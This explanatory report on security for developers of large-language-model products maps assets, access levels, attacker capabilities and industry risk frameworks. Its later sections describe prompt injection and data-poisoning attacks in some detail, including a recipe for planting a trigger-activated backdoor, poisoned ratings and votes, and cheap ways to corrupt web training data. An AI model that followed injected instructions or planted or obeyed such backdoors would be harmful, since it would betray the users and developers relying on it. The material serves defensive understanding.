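# Security for developers building on large language models: how access to the model and its training changes the attack surface

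## How a language model is built and served, and what an attacker can control

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on such models. Most applications reuse an existing model because training one from scratch takes so much computing and labour, as Moia, Sanz and colleagues note in *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems.

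Some developers send text to a model that another organisation runs. Others download a model and run it themselves, or train it further. Each arrangement has its own attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker can influence the system or get information from it. Most of these points belong to a particular stage of building or running a model.

### From raw text to a trained model

Developers of general-purpose models start by gathering a dataset of text from web crawls, code repositories, Wikipedia and similar sources. It contains too much text for any team to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, or weights, may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. This document, also known as AI 100-2, is the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of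 Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The dataset and the scripts that download and filter it are the first assets to protect.

In the next stage, pretraining, the training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more from mixtures heavy in science and reasoning. Pretraining adds two assets: the training code with its settings, and the weights, which the program saves at intervals as checkpoints.

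A freshly pretrained model (a base model) continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a family of models for Indian languages, it still has to learn to follow requests, call tools, keep up a conversation and answer in the language the user asked for. Supervised fine-tuning teaches this from examples of requests with good responses. The example set is far smaller than the pretraining data, and developers choose it more carefully and create some of it themselves. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes running a coding tool on multi-step tasks and recording the edits, tool calls and test results, so that the model would learn the whole loop of editing, running and testing code.

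These examples often include a company's own data, which makes them more sensitive than web text. A less obvious asset is the record of which checkpoint came from which. The Indian-language model team discarded one training run because of a data-splitting error, rebuilt that part of the curriculum, and published a table of the runs that led to the released model. Without such a record, a developer who later discovers a bad batch of data cannot tell which models it affected.

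In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are then scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can be based on human preferences. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that Vassilev and colleagues use as an example, human raters compared answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions were used as scores in training. If a task has a checkable answer, a program can do the scoring instead. The Trinity team preferred such checks and used a reward model only for prompts without a clear right answer.

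*Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run that took 763 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what pretraining a large model takes. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt, across four environments: mathematics, structured data formats, a workplace assistant with tools, and multiple-choice questions. The assets at this stage are the human comparisons, the reward model, and the environments with their scoring code, which an attacker could change to alter what the model learns to do.

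Developers also use both kinds of later training to make a model refuse harmful requests. By then, pretraining has already given the model the capabilities needed to fulfill them, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may try to recover those capabilities.

### From weights to a product

A finished model is stored as a set of large files. To serve it, an operator loads the weights onto machines with graphics processors and runs software that turns incoming text into tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Customers usually reach this software over the internet through an application programming interface (API), with a secret key that identifies them. Serving adds the weight files, the serving software, the keys and the logs to the list of assets. The logs can contain anything users type, including sensitive information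 they shouldn't have entered. Customers commonly share one model, and Moia and colleagues point out that sharing can let data leak from one customer to another. Running a separate instance for each customer is safer but costs more.

Around the model sits the application. Its developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's text. Many applications also retrieve documents, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, breaks it into five steps:

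1. The application collects documents such as wiki pages, tickets and emails.
2. It cuts them into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the results in an index.
3. When a question arrives, it fetches the chunks that match best.
4. It inserts those chunks into the prompt.
5. The model writes an answer from the enlarged prompt.

An application can also offer the model tools, which are functions such as searching the web, querying a database or sending an email. The model writes a request for a tool, and the application runs the tool. If the application then feeds the result back to the model and lets it choose the next step, the system is an agent. The developer now has to look after a system prompt, a document index, tool permissions, passwords for connected systems and another set of logs.

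The model receives the system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved pages and the tool results as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that arrangement forces it to treat a retrieved page as information rather than instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many vulnerabilities in language-model applications to this fact. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

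### Five levels of access

In this report, the developer is whoever builds the product, and the end user is the person who types into it. Both may depend on the same hosted model, but they control different parts of the system. The developer decides what the system prompt contains, which documents and tools the model can reach, and whether a filter or a human approval step stands between the model's output and any action. The end user controls a message and perhaps an uploaded file, though this varies with the product. Moia and colleagues observe that a chatbot user fully controls what the model receives, whereas in many other applications the software composes the query on the user's behalf.

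How much of the model the developer controls is the access level. There are five:

- Hosted use. The developer sends prompts to a provider's model and cannot change its weights. A shop that builds a help-desk assistant on a commercial API is at this level.
- Hosted fine-tuning. The developer uploads training examples, and the provider adjusts a copy of its model and keeps the weights. An insurer might do this with a few thousand well-written claims letters.
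- Self-hosting. The developer runs downloaded weights on infrastructure it controls. A hospital might choose this so that patient notes stay on its own servers.
- Fine-tuning of open weights. The developer takes published weights and trains them further. For *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026), researchers adapted the public model Qwen3.5-27B to imitate retail customers. They trained small add-on matrices that amounted to less than 1% of the parameters and merged them into the model before serving it.
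- Training from scratch. The developer runs every stage, as the Instella-MoE team did.

The table lists who holds each asset at each level. "Provider" means the organisation that trained the model or runs it for others.

| Asset | Hosted use | Hosted fine-tuning | Self-hosting | Fine-tuning of open weights | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, document index, tool permissions, application logs | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
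| Latest fine-tuning examples | Provider | Developer and provider | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Servers and serving software | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Weights | Provider | Provider | Developer (a public copy) | Developer | Developer |
| Code for the latest training | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Pretraining data | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer |

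A level describes one model in a product, not the whole company. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a product that sends a single request through a hosted general model, a self-hosted classifier and a fine-tuned model for document search. It advises developers to record responsibilities for each component. Several published schemes also assign specific risks to each party.

Read from left to right, the table suggests that every component a developer controls makes new defences possible but also has to be defended. The evidence on each kind of attack can support or undercut this idea. Weights are the clearest example. A developer who has them can train the model to disregard instructions in retrieved pages, study its internal activity, or try to train a bad behaviour away. But the developer also has to protect the files. Nobody needs to steal a self-hosted copy of public weights, but somebody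 could still replace it with an altered one.

For a small team, moving from a hosted model to its own servers could easily bring more burdens than benefits. The team has to secure those servers from the first day, but it can use the defences that rely on access to the weights only if it has people who know how to train models.

### What the attacker can reach

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by what the attacker is able to control, and name four capabilities.

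An attacker who controls training data can insert or change some of the examples a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. One possible result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. The attacker has to plant the backdoor during training and then get the trigger into the finished model's input. Planting it does not require an account with the developer, since publishing a web page that is later crawled for training data may be enough.

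An attacker with control of resources can edit something the model will read while in use, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in the text and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. The victim is often a user who made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.

Query access is the ability to send the model prompts and see its answers, which any customer has. An attacker with query access can attempt direct prompt injection, which means typing instructions meant to override the developer's. The attacker can also try to extract the system prompt, or to copy the model by collecting its answers. Some interfaces return token probabilities as well as text, and these help an attacker reconstruct the model.

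An attacker controls the model if they can change its weights, either through a provider's fine-tuning service or because the weights are public. They can then remove the model's refusals, or plant a backdoor and offer the altered model for others to download. Altering a private copy doesn't affect anyone else's, so the risk for a developer who self-hosts is downloading a copy that was already altered.

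The list has gaps that matter to developers who do more than use a hosted model. For older predictive systems such as spam filters, the same taxonomy includes control of source code, where the attacker modifies the training algorithm or a library it relies on. The list for generative models has no separate entry for this, though their developers have just as much code to protect. The taxonomy also leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, so none of the four capabilities covers using a stolen password to copy a weight file.

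Attackers also differ in what they are after, and here too Vassilev and colleagues count four goals:

- Availability: preventing other people from getting timely use of the system, for example with inputs that make it compute far more than usual.
- Integrity: making the system produce output that suits the attacker, such as a false summary or insecure code.
- Privacy: obtaining restricted information. This covers training data and the documents a model can retrieve, and also the weights, which most security specialists would file under confidentiality.
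- Misuse: getting past the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it. A prompt that does this is a jailbreak.

In misuse, the attacker may be a paying customer, and the person harmed may have no connection with the product. The taxonomy's index lists prompt injection under all four goals, so the technique alone does not identify the attacker's goal. The harm from a successful injection depends on the application. An injection against a chatbot with no tools or private documents may produce an embarrassing screenshot, while one against an agent that can read and send email might leak the user's correspondence.

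These categories seem likely to last. NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and still classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the system as any customer would. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who has a model's public weights but not its training data strictly has gray-box access, but security researchers, including Vassilev and colleagues, commonly call access to the weights white-box.

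An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the output, and use those calculations to search for a string that forces a particular answer. The search runs on the attacker's own machine, where no provider can log it or cut it off, whereas a black-box attacker has to send queries that the provider can count and limit. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because some strings that researchers found on open models also worked on closed ones.

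White-box tests show defenders how a system holds up against the best-informed opponent. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks in this category, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. A company that fine-tunes a popular open model on private data should expect opponents with partial knowledge, who have the parent model to practise on but not the company's own version.

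## Which risks fall to those who train, run or only call a model

Holding an asset is not the same as being able to protect it. A shop that calls a hosted model does not hold the weights, but it alone decides whether a manipulated model can issue refunds. Several organisations have published schemes that divide the risks among the parties. These schemes differ, and in at least one case they assign the same job to opposite parties.

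### Google's creators and consumers

*Risks*, a page of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), lists 15 risks and defines two roles. Model creators train or develop models for themselves or others, and model consumers use models to build products. For each risk, Google names the role or roles that can put the relevant controls (protective measures) in place. Google assigns four risks to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both.

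| Risk | What goes wrong | Who can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker changes training data to degrade or steer the model | Creator |
| Unauthorized training data | The creator trains on data it has no right to use | Creator |
| Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code, dependencies or weights | Creator |
| Excessive data handling | An organisation collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Creator |
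| Denial of ML service | Costly queries make the model unavailable | Consumer |
| Model reverse engineering | Someone clones the model by studying its inputs and outputs | Consumer |
| Insecure integrated component | A flaw in a plugin, library or application lets an attacker in | Consumer |
| Insecure model output | Unchecked output harms a user or another system | Consumer |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something nobody intended | Consumer |
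| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions planted in its input | Both |
| Model evasion | Small changes to an input produce a wrong answer | Both |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Queries bring out private training data, chats or prompts | Both |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts about a person | Both |
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Both |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the software that deploys or serves the model | Both |

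Most of this is easy to accept, but assigning the risk of model reverse engineering to consumers alone is odd. In Google's description, the attacker calls an API that has no rate limit, collects thousands of question-and-answer pairs and trains a cheap copy on them. The only control Google lists is managing access to the application. That control works if the attacker uses the consumer's chat window, but an attacker can also open an account with the provider, and then only the provider can slow the queries down.

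ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, assigns the responsibility the opposite way. It requires a company that created or adapted a model and offers an API to outsiders to guard against attacks through the API, for example by limiting how fast anyone can query it. The two documents may differ less than they appear to, because a company that serves its own model has also built a product on it and so counts as a consumer in Google's terms. But a small developer who reads Google's list literally would take on a job it can only partly do. The same problem arises with denial of service.

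Two of the creators' risks also seem too narrowly assigned. The first is excessive data handling, which Google illustrates with Samsung's ban on ChatGPT after source code leaked through prompts. But an application also keeps its own logs, and Google notes under another heading that these can contain whatever a connected calendar returned. A shop that stores chats for longer than its privacy policy permits has this problem on its own servers, whoever made the model. The second is model source tampering. A creator can publish a cryptographic hash of its weight files (a short fingerprint that changes if the files change), and ETSI requires this when others receive the files, but only the party that downloaded the files can check its copy against the hash.

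Having only two roles, creator and consumer, causes problems. A company that fine-tunes open weights is a creator of its own training examples and a consumer of everything that was done to the model earlier. Assigning a risk to "both" roles can also hide a large difference, because a developer who only calls a hosted model has no serving software to protect from tampering.

### The OWASP AI Exchange's questions

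OWASP AI Exchange describes three ways a company can obtain a model, each adding duties to the one before. A company that uses a hosted model is responsible for its application, prompts, retrieved data, user identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. A company that runs somebody else's model must also choose it, check its files, isolate and patch the servers, and provide enough capacity. A company that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data, training pipeline, evaluation and decision to release. Hosted fine-tuning falls between the first and third arrangements, and the company and the provider share the responsibilities.

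For a particular product, the developer then works through a decision tree. Its main branches are these:

| Question | Answer | Threats the developer has to consider | What passes to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | Supplier | A model that arrives already poisoned | Keeping the data and the training process clean |
| | Developer | Poisoned data, tampering during development, leaks of sensitive training data, theft of a valuable model | Nothing |
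| Who runs the model? | Supplier | An untrustworthy host | Protecting the running model from changes |
| | Developer | Changes to the running model | Nothing |
| Does the application insert text into the input? | Yes | Manipulated documents, memory or system prompts; instructions hidden in untrusted text; leaks from the document store | Security of the store, if the supplier hosts it |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Leaks of prompts and of retrieved text | Securing its own copies, if it runs the model |

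If the model writes text, a reply might contain a malicious script that a browser would run. Every kind of manipulation becomes more harmful if the model can trigger actions. All developers have to consider overuse that exhausts the service or the budget. For direct prompt injection, where users type the hostile instructions themselves, the Exchange suggests first checking test results to see whether the supplier has done enough for the intended use.

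Much of the tree's value is that an answer can also rule out a threat. A company whose training data is not sensitive need not defend against attempts to reconstruct that data from the model. The Exchange says people often protect against threats that do not matter to them. It also regards indirect prompt injection as a theoretical threat when an agent reads untrusted text but the company fears only a leak of its data and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. This second example needs more care, because the Exchange also warns that a model's answer can include a link or an image whose web address contains the stolen data. A chat window that loads images automatically can therefore send data to an attacker, and a developer who thinks only of email might wrongly rule out the threat.

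When a developer fine-tunes open weights, both the supplier and the developer have trained the model, so the safest course is to follow the branches for both.

### Scopes, roles and overlays

Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, sorts companies by how much of the model and its data they own. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* has five scopes:

1. Employees use a public AI service, such as a chatbot.
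2. The company buys business software with AI features inside.
3. It builds its own application on an existing model, which it reaches through an API.
4. It fine-tunes an existing model with its own data.
5. It trains a model from scratch.

The first two scopes cover companies that only buy AI, which the other schemes mostly leave out. Self-hosting has no scope of its own. A hospital that runs an unmodified open model on its own servers would fit Scope 3 best, but would also have to take care of those servers.

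When a developer fine-tunes a model, anyone with permission to query it may be able to draw out anything it learned. A database can let one employee see a row and hide it from another, but a model has no such control. AWS's *Securing generative AI* therefore advises companies to classify a tuned model at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on claims files, the model becomes as confidential as the files. The insurer can avoid this by leaving the files out of training and retrieving them when needed, because the application can then check the user's rights before any text reaches the model. Fine-tuning also makes data harder to delete. If a customer exercises the European right to erasure, AWS regards removing the data and retraining the model as the only fully effective remedy.

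Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can control its use without holding its weights. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* lists the customised model as controlled by the customer, and the pretrained model and its training data as controlled by the provider. But AWS keeps the customised model's files in storage that AWS controls. The customer can encrypt those files with its own key and decide which accounts may use the model.

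ETSI, a European standards body, adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. It set 30 September 2026 as the latest date for new national standards, or national endorsements, based on the text. The standard contains 13 principles, from design to disposal, and five roles:

- Developers create or adapt a model or a system. This covers the maker of a hosted model, and also a shop that builds a help desk on top of it.
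- System Operators embed or deploy a model or system in their infrastructure, or maintain it.
- Data Custodians control the permissions for data and its integrity.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected Entities are people and technologies that the system touches indirectly.

One organisation can hold several roles, and the shop would probably be Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian at once. The Data Custodian role usefully extends Google's two roles because it covers whoever decides which documents go into a search index.

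ETSI's scheme also differs in that many of its duties are from one party to another. A model maker that cannot resolve a threat must tell the operators, who must tell the end users. Operators must test a system before they deploy it, and the makers must support them. Anyone planning to use a released model must rerun its evaluations. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and should study the logs for changes in behaviour. The shop in a hosted arrangement can meet all of its own duties, though how much it can test depends on the help it receives.

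The US government has a comparable but much less advanced project. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already follow. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting, changing and adding controls. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026. It is now called COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

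Under the new name, NIST still plans overlays for five uses: adapting and using generative assistants, using and fine-tuning predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. As of the October update, the project page had only an August 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive systems. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, which predates the renaming, the overlay for AI developers would connect the catalogue to NIST's guidance on secure development and on misuse of powerful models. Language-model developers have no finished overlay to follow, and those who need to comply with SP 800-53 have to match its controls to their systems themselves.

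### What OWASP's 2026 list asks of developers

The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is a ranking of risks from OWASP's GenAI Security Project, a sister of the AI Exchange. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Summaries in Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) give roughly this advice for each entry:

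1. Prompt injection: assume that planted instructions will eventually get past the model, and limit what it can do and where its output can go.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: redact logs, tool requests and reasoning traces by the same rules as the final answer.
3. Excessive agency: give the model as few tools and permissions as possible, and check privileged requests in ordinary code.
4. Supply chain: verify model files by hash or signature, since documentation cannot guarantee their origin.
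5. Data and model poisoning: look beyond the original training data to fine-tuning, document stores and the distribution of models.
6. Unbounded consumption: cap spending as well as the number of requests, because a single request can be expensive.
7. Misinformation: base answers on current, authoritative sources and verify claims before acting on them.
8. Hidden context exposure: never rely on the system prompt staying secret.
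9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: enforce each user's permissions when the application searches for documents.
10. Improper output handling: validate output before a browser or another program uses it.

Nearly all of this is work on the application, which a developer can do without touching the weights. The exceptions are supply chain risks and poisoning. Respan, which sells security testing, says that testing for these requires access to the build pipeline, the model store and the route by which data enters. Customers of a hosted model have no such access for the model itself. Respan advises recording these categories as untested, because readers would take a clean report to mean that they had been tested.

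The 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 is the first to draw on incident data as well as a practitioner vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the data comprised 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

If OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because it would be just as low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection or if victims did not recognise the attack. Misinformation was the reverse, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. The vote and the incident record agreed on excessive agency,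 which rose from sixth place to third. The call to cut back tools and permissions therefore has the firmest support of any major change in the list, and developers can act on it at every access level.

### One assistant at five access levels

Suppose a company sells kitchen appliances online and wants an assistant for its customers. The assistant searches manuals and past support tickets, looks up orders and can issue refunds. AWS uses a similar customer-support chatbot as its example for Scope 3, where the model is hosted. To fine-tune a hosted model, the company would upload old tickets with good replies. It could also download an open model and either run it unchanged or fine-tune it on the tickets. It could even train its own model from scratch, though few retailers would consider that.

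The table assigns 13 risks according to who can act to prevent them. A dash means that the risk hardly arises.

| Risk | Hosted use | Hosted fine-tuning | Self-hosting | Fine-tuning of open weights | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool with too much authority | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Replies with harmful code or links | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
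| False documents in the search index | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Instructions hidden in a ticket | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Developer |
| Customers' messages leaking from logs | Shared | Shared | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Overload or runaway costs | Shared | Shared | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Break-in through the serving software | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer | Developer |
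| Altered model files | Provider | Provider | Shared | Shared | Developer |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Poisoned examples in the latest fine-tuning | Provider | Shared | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Old tickets reappearing in answers after training | – | Developer | – | Developer | Developer |
| Theft of the weight files | Provider | Shared | – | Developer | Developer |
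| Copying the model through queries | Shared | Shared | – | Developer | Developer |

The developer alone is responsible for three of the 13 risks in hosted use, four in hosted fine-tuning, six in self-hosting, ten when it fine-tunes open weights, and all 13 when it trains from scratch. These counts don't measure how serious each risk is. The three risks for which the developer alone is responsible in every case include the refund tool, through which an attacker could take money directly.

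If another organisation trained the model, it and the shop share responsibility for defending against hidden instructions. That organisation can train the model to resist them, and the shop can limit what a successful attack achieves. If the shop hosts the model itself, the provider publishes a fingerprint of the model files so that the shop can detect alterations. The shop checks its copy against the fingerprint and protects that copy from then on.

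Moving from hosted fine-tuning to self-hosting an unmodified model adds some risks and removes others. The shop becomes responsible for the servers, logs and capacity, but the model no longer contains old tickets that it could leak. The model is also public, so it has no secret weights to steal or copy. A shop whose main fear is leaking customer data might reasonably prefer to self-host an unmodified model and retrieve tickets when it needs them, provided it has someone to run the servers. Otherwise, as OWASP AI Exchange points out, a vendor may protect its environment better than the shop could protect its own.

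### Accountability for a model the customer cannot inspect

Every "Provider" in the table depends on work that the shop cannot see. This is a central concern of *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, published in January 2024 by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a group of security and machine-learning specialists. The analysis identified 81 risks. Gary McGraw, who leads the institute, attributes 23 of them (28%) to the black-box foundation model, a general-purpose model whose construction outsiders cannot examine. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024), the makers' checks on the training data tend to be shallow because there is too much of it. The risk counts come from studying how these systems fit together, so they show where problems could start, not how often they occur.

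In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, McGraw argues that open models carry these risks too, and that further training on a company's own material does not remove them. Published weights do not show which texts the model was trained on, but they do let a skilled developer attempt repairs.

OWASP AI Exchange says that "Supplier boundaries do not remove accountability." If the assistant insults a customer or leaks an address, the customer will complain to the shop. This arguably makes the shop answer for things it cannot check, and the Exchange partly concedes this by calling providers "typically not very open" about their countermeasures. It also describes a supplier as responsible, but not necessarily accountable, for poisoned, confidential or copyrighted material in the training data, so the party that could have prevented a problem may not be the one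 held accountable for it.

Contracts are the usual way to handle these risks. The Exchange suggests asking where the model runs, what the provider logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether it trains on customers' input. A "private instance" may mean only that the API is private, while the model runs on a cluster the vendor operates. A court can override even a good agreement, as happened when OpenAI had to retain logs for a lawsuit. ETSI recommends that contracts also set out who helps whom after an incident. A contract settles who pays and gives the provider a reason to be careful, but it does not show whether the training data was clean. Small customers often cannot negotiate the standard terms.

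The shop can also gather evidence from the provider's test reports or its own tests. Testing works reasonably well for behaviour that shows up in conversation, such as following hostile instructions, but badly for a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger. The Exchange also warns that a change to the model, the prompt or a tool can invalidate earlier findings. ETSI recommends that makers offer versioned APIs and early access to new models, which would at least let the shop test an update before its customers use it.

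Fuller disclosure would address the cause of the problem. ETSI asks model makers to document where public training data came from, with at least the web address and the date of collection, so that the makers can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. The standard requires makers to keep this documentation ("shall") but only recommends that they share it and their test findings with operators ("should"). An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protections and tell its end users. Makers' mandatory duties to operators include supplying file hashes, warning of threats they cannot resolve and giving the information that operators need to guide their users.

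Requiring operators to justify using a badly documented model may lead them to prefer well-documented ones. This only works if they have a choice, however, and ETSI's own example of an acceptable justification is that no other supplier existed. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, the Berryville Institute wants regulators to deal with black-box models first and with their downstream use only afterwards. That would put the duty on the companies that train the models, which know the most about them, but it wouldn't help an operator that has to choose a model now.

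When a supplier will not provide the information a customer needs, the Exchange lists three options: accept the risk, add protections, or choose another supplier. OWASP's advice in the 2026 list, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," is most useful for the second option. The shop can set a refund limit in ordinary code without any information from the provider, and the limit holds whether the model went wrong because of poisoned data, a hidden instruction or a plain mistake. Neither this limit nor any permission setting protects against harmful text, such as dangerous advice to a customer about a gas oven, so the shop would do better to send such questions to a person.

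## Poisoned training data

Outsiders, any of whom could be an attacker, contribute data to every stage of training. Strangers write the web pages used in pretraining, and contractors, raters and users supply some of the data for later stages.

### How poisoned text gets in

Pretraining is the most exposed stage because so much of its data comes from the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in public comment sections would reach a training set. Without posting anything on real sites, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open dataset.

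About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final set, or roughly 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. The real numbers may be higher, since a saved page does not show whether the site blocks automated posting. Poisoning through advertisements would not work, because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

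An older attack targets datasets that are only lists of links. Developers download the linked files when they train, perhaps years after the list was made, and by then some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace the files. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images. When they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy (0.00025% of the set), the model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

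The same researchers found a weakness in how Wikipedia publishes copies of itself. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before its turn. The bad edit would stay in the copy even if a volunteer reverted it minutes later. Ignoring bans and limits on editing, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they examined. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker could change the data. Carlini and colleagues showed that doing so was cheap, although they found no sign that anybody had used the expired domains.

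Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker might infiltrate them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but add that the feasibility of such attacks is less well studied. A purchased dataset can also look harmless when it is poisoned. For *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while writing very short answers to 52,000 general requests. They then deleted every answer that seemed to allude to the subject. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be concise, but other models trained on them picked up the preference.

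A dishonest rater can also poison the human feedback used in training by preferring the harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. According to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), poisoning 0.5% of the ratings was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the backdoor survived the subsequent reinforcement learning only when a larger and probably impractical share was poisoned.

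Some providers also train on the votes that ordinary users give to answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can exploit this without being able to write the answers directly. The user asks the model to flip a coin and give one of two replies, then votes for the false one. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, a model with 7 billion parameters chose the false financial headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. Open-ended answers were harder to change. Invented facts rarely appeared in them, but insecure code appeared in 60% of programming answers when a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The experiment simulated a provider that trains on votes without screening them, so it does not show how well a commercial provider's checks would work.

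### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish when it sees a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Their method shows the mechanism in its simplest form:

1. Take the opening of an ordinary document, up to 1,000 characters long.
2. Add the trigger.
3. Add between 400 and 900 tokens picked at random.
4. Mix the result into the training data.

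In a poisoned document, the model's usual next-token predictions work well up to the trigger. They fail after it, and each failure shifts the weights a little towards expecting random tokens. The openings differ between poisoned documents, so the trigger is the only reliable sign that gibberish will follow. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to correct this association, but they keep the model's other behaviour normal.

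An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data can include examples of how the model should respond both with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues paired harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions followed by the trigger with compliant answers. The model learned to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger was present.

Searching training data for suspicious triggers will not always work, because poisoned text does not have to contain the trigger. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to create training text that taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt, even though the text contained neither. They needed to poison less than 0.005% of the tokens. They designed the method to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data.

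### About 250 documents, whatever the model's size

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker controlled. On that view larger models were safer, since they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more. Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in October 2025 by training 72 models from scratch. The models had four sizes, and each set of training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The standard runs used 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text:

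| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
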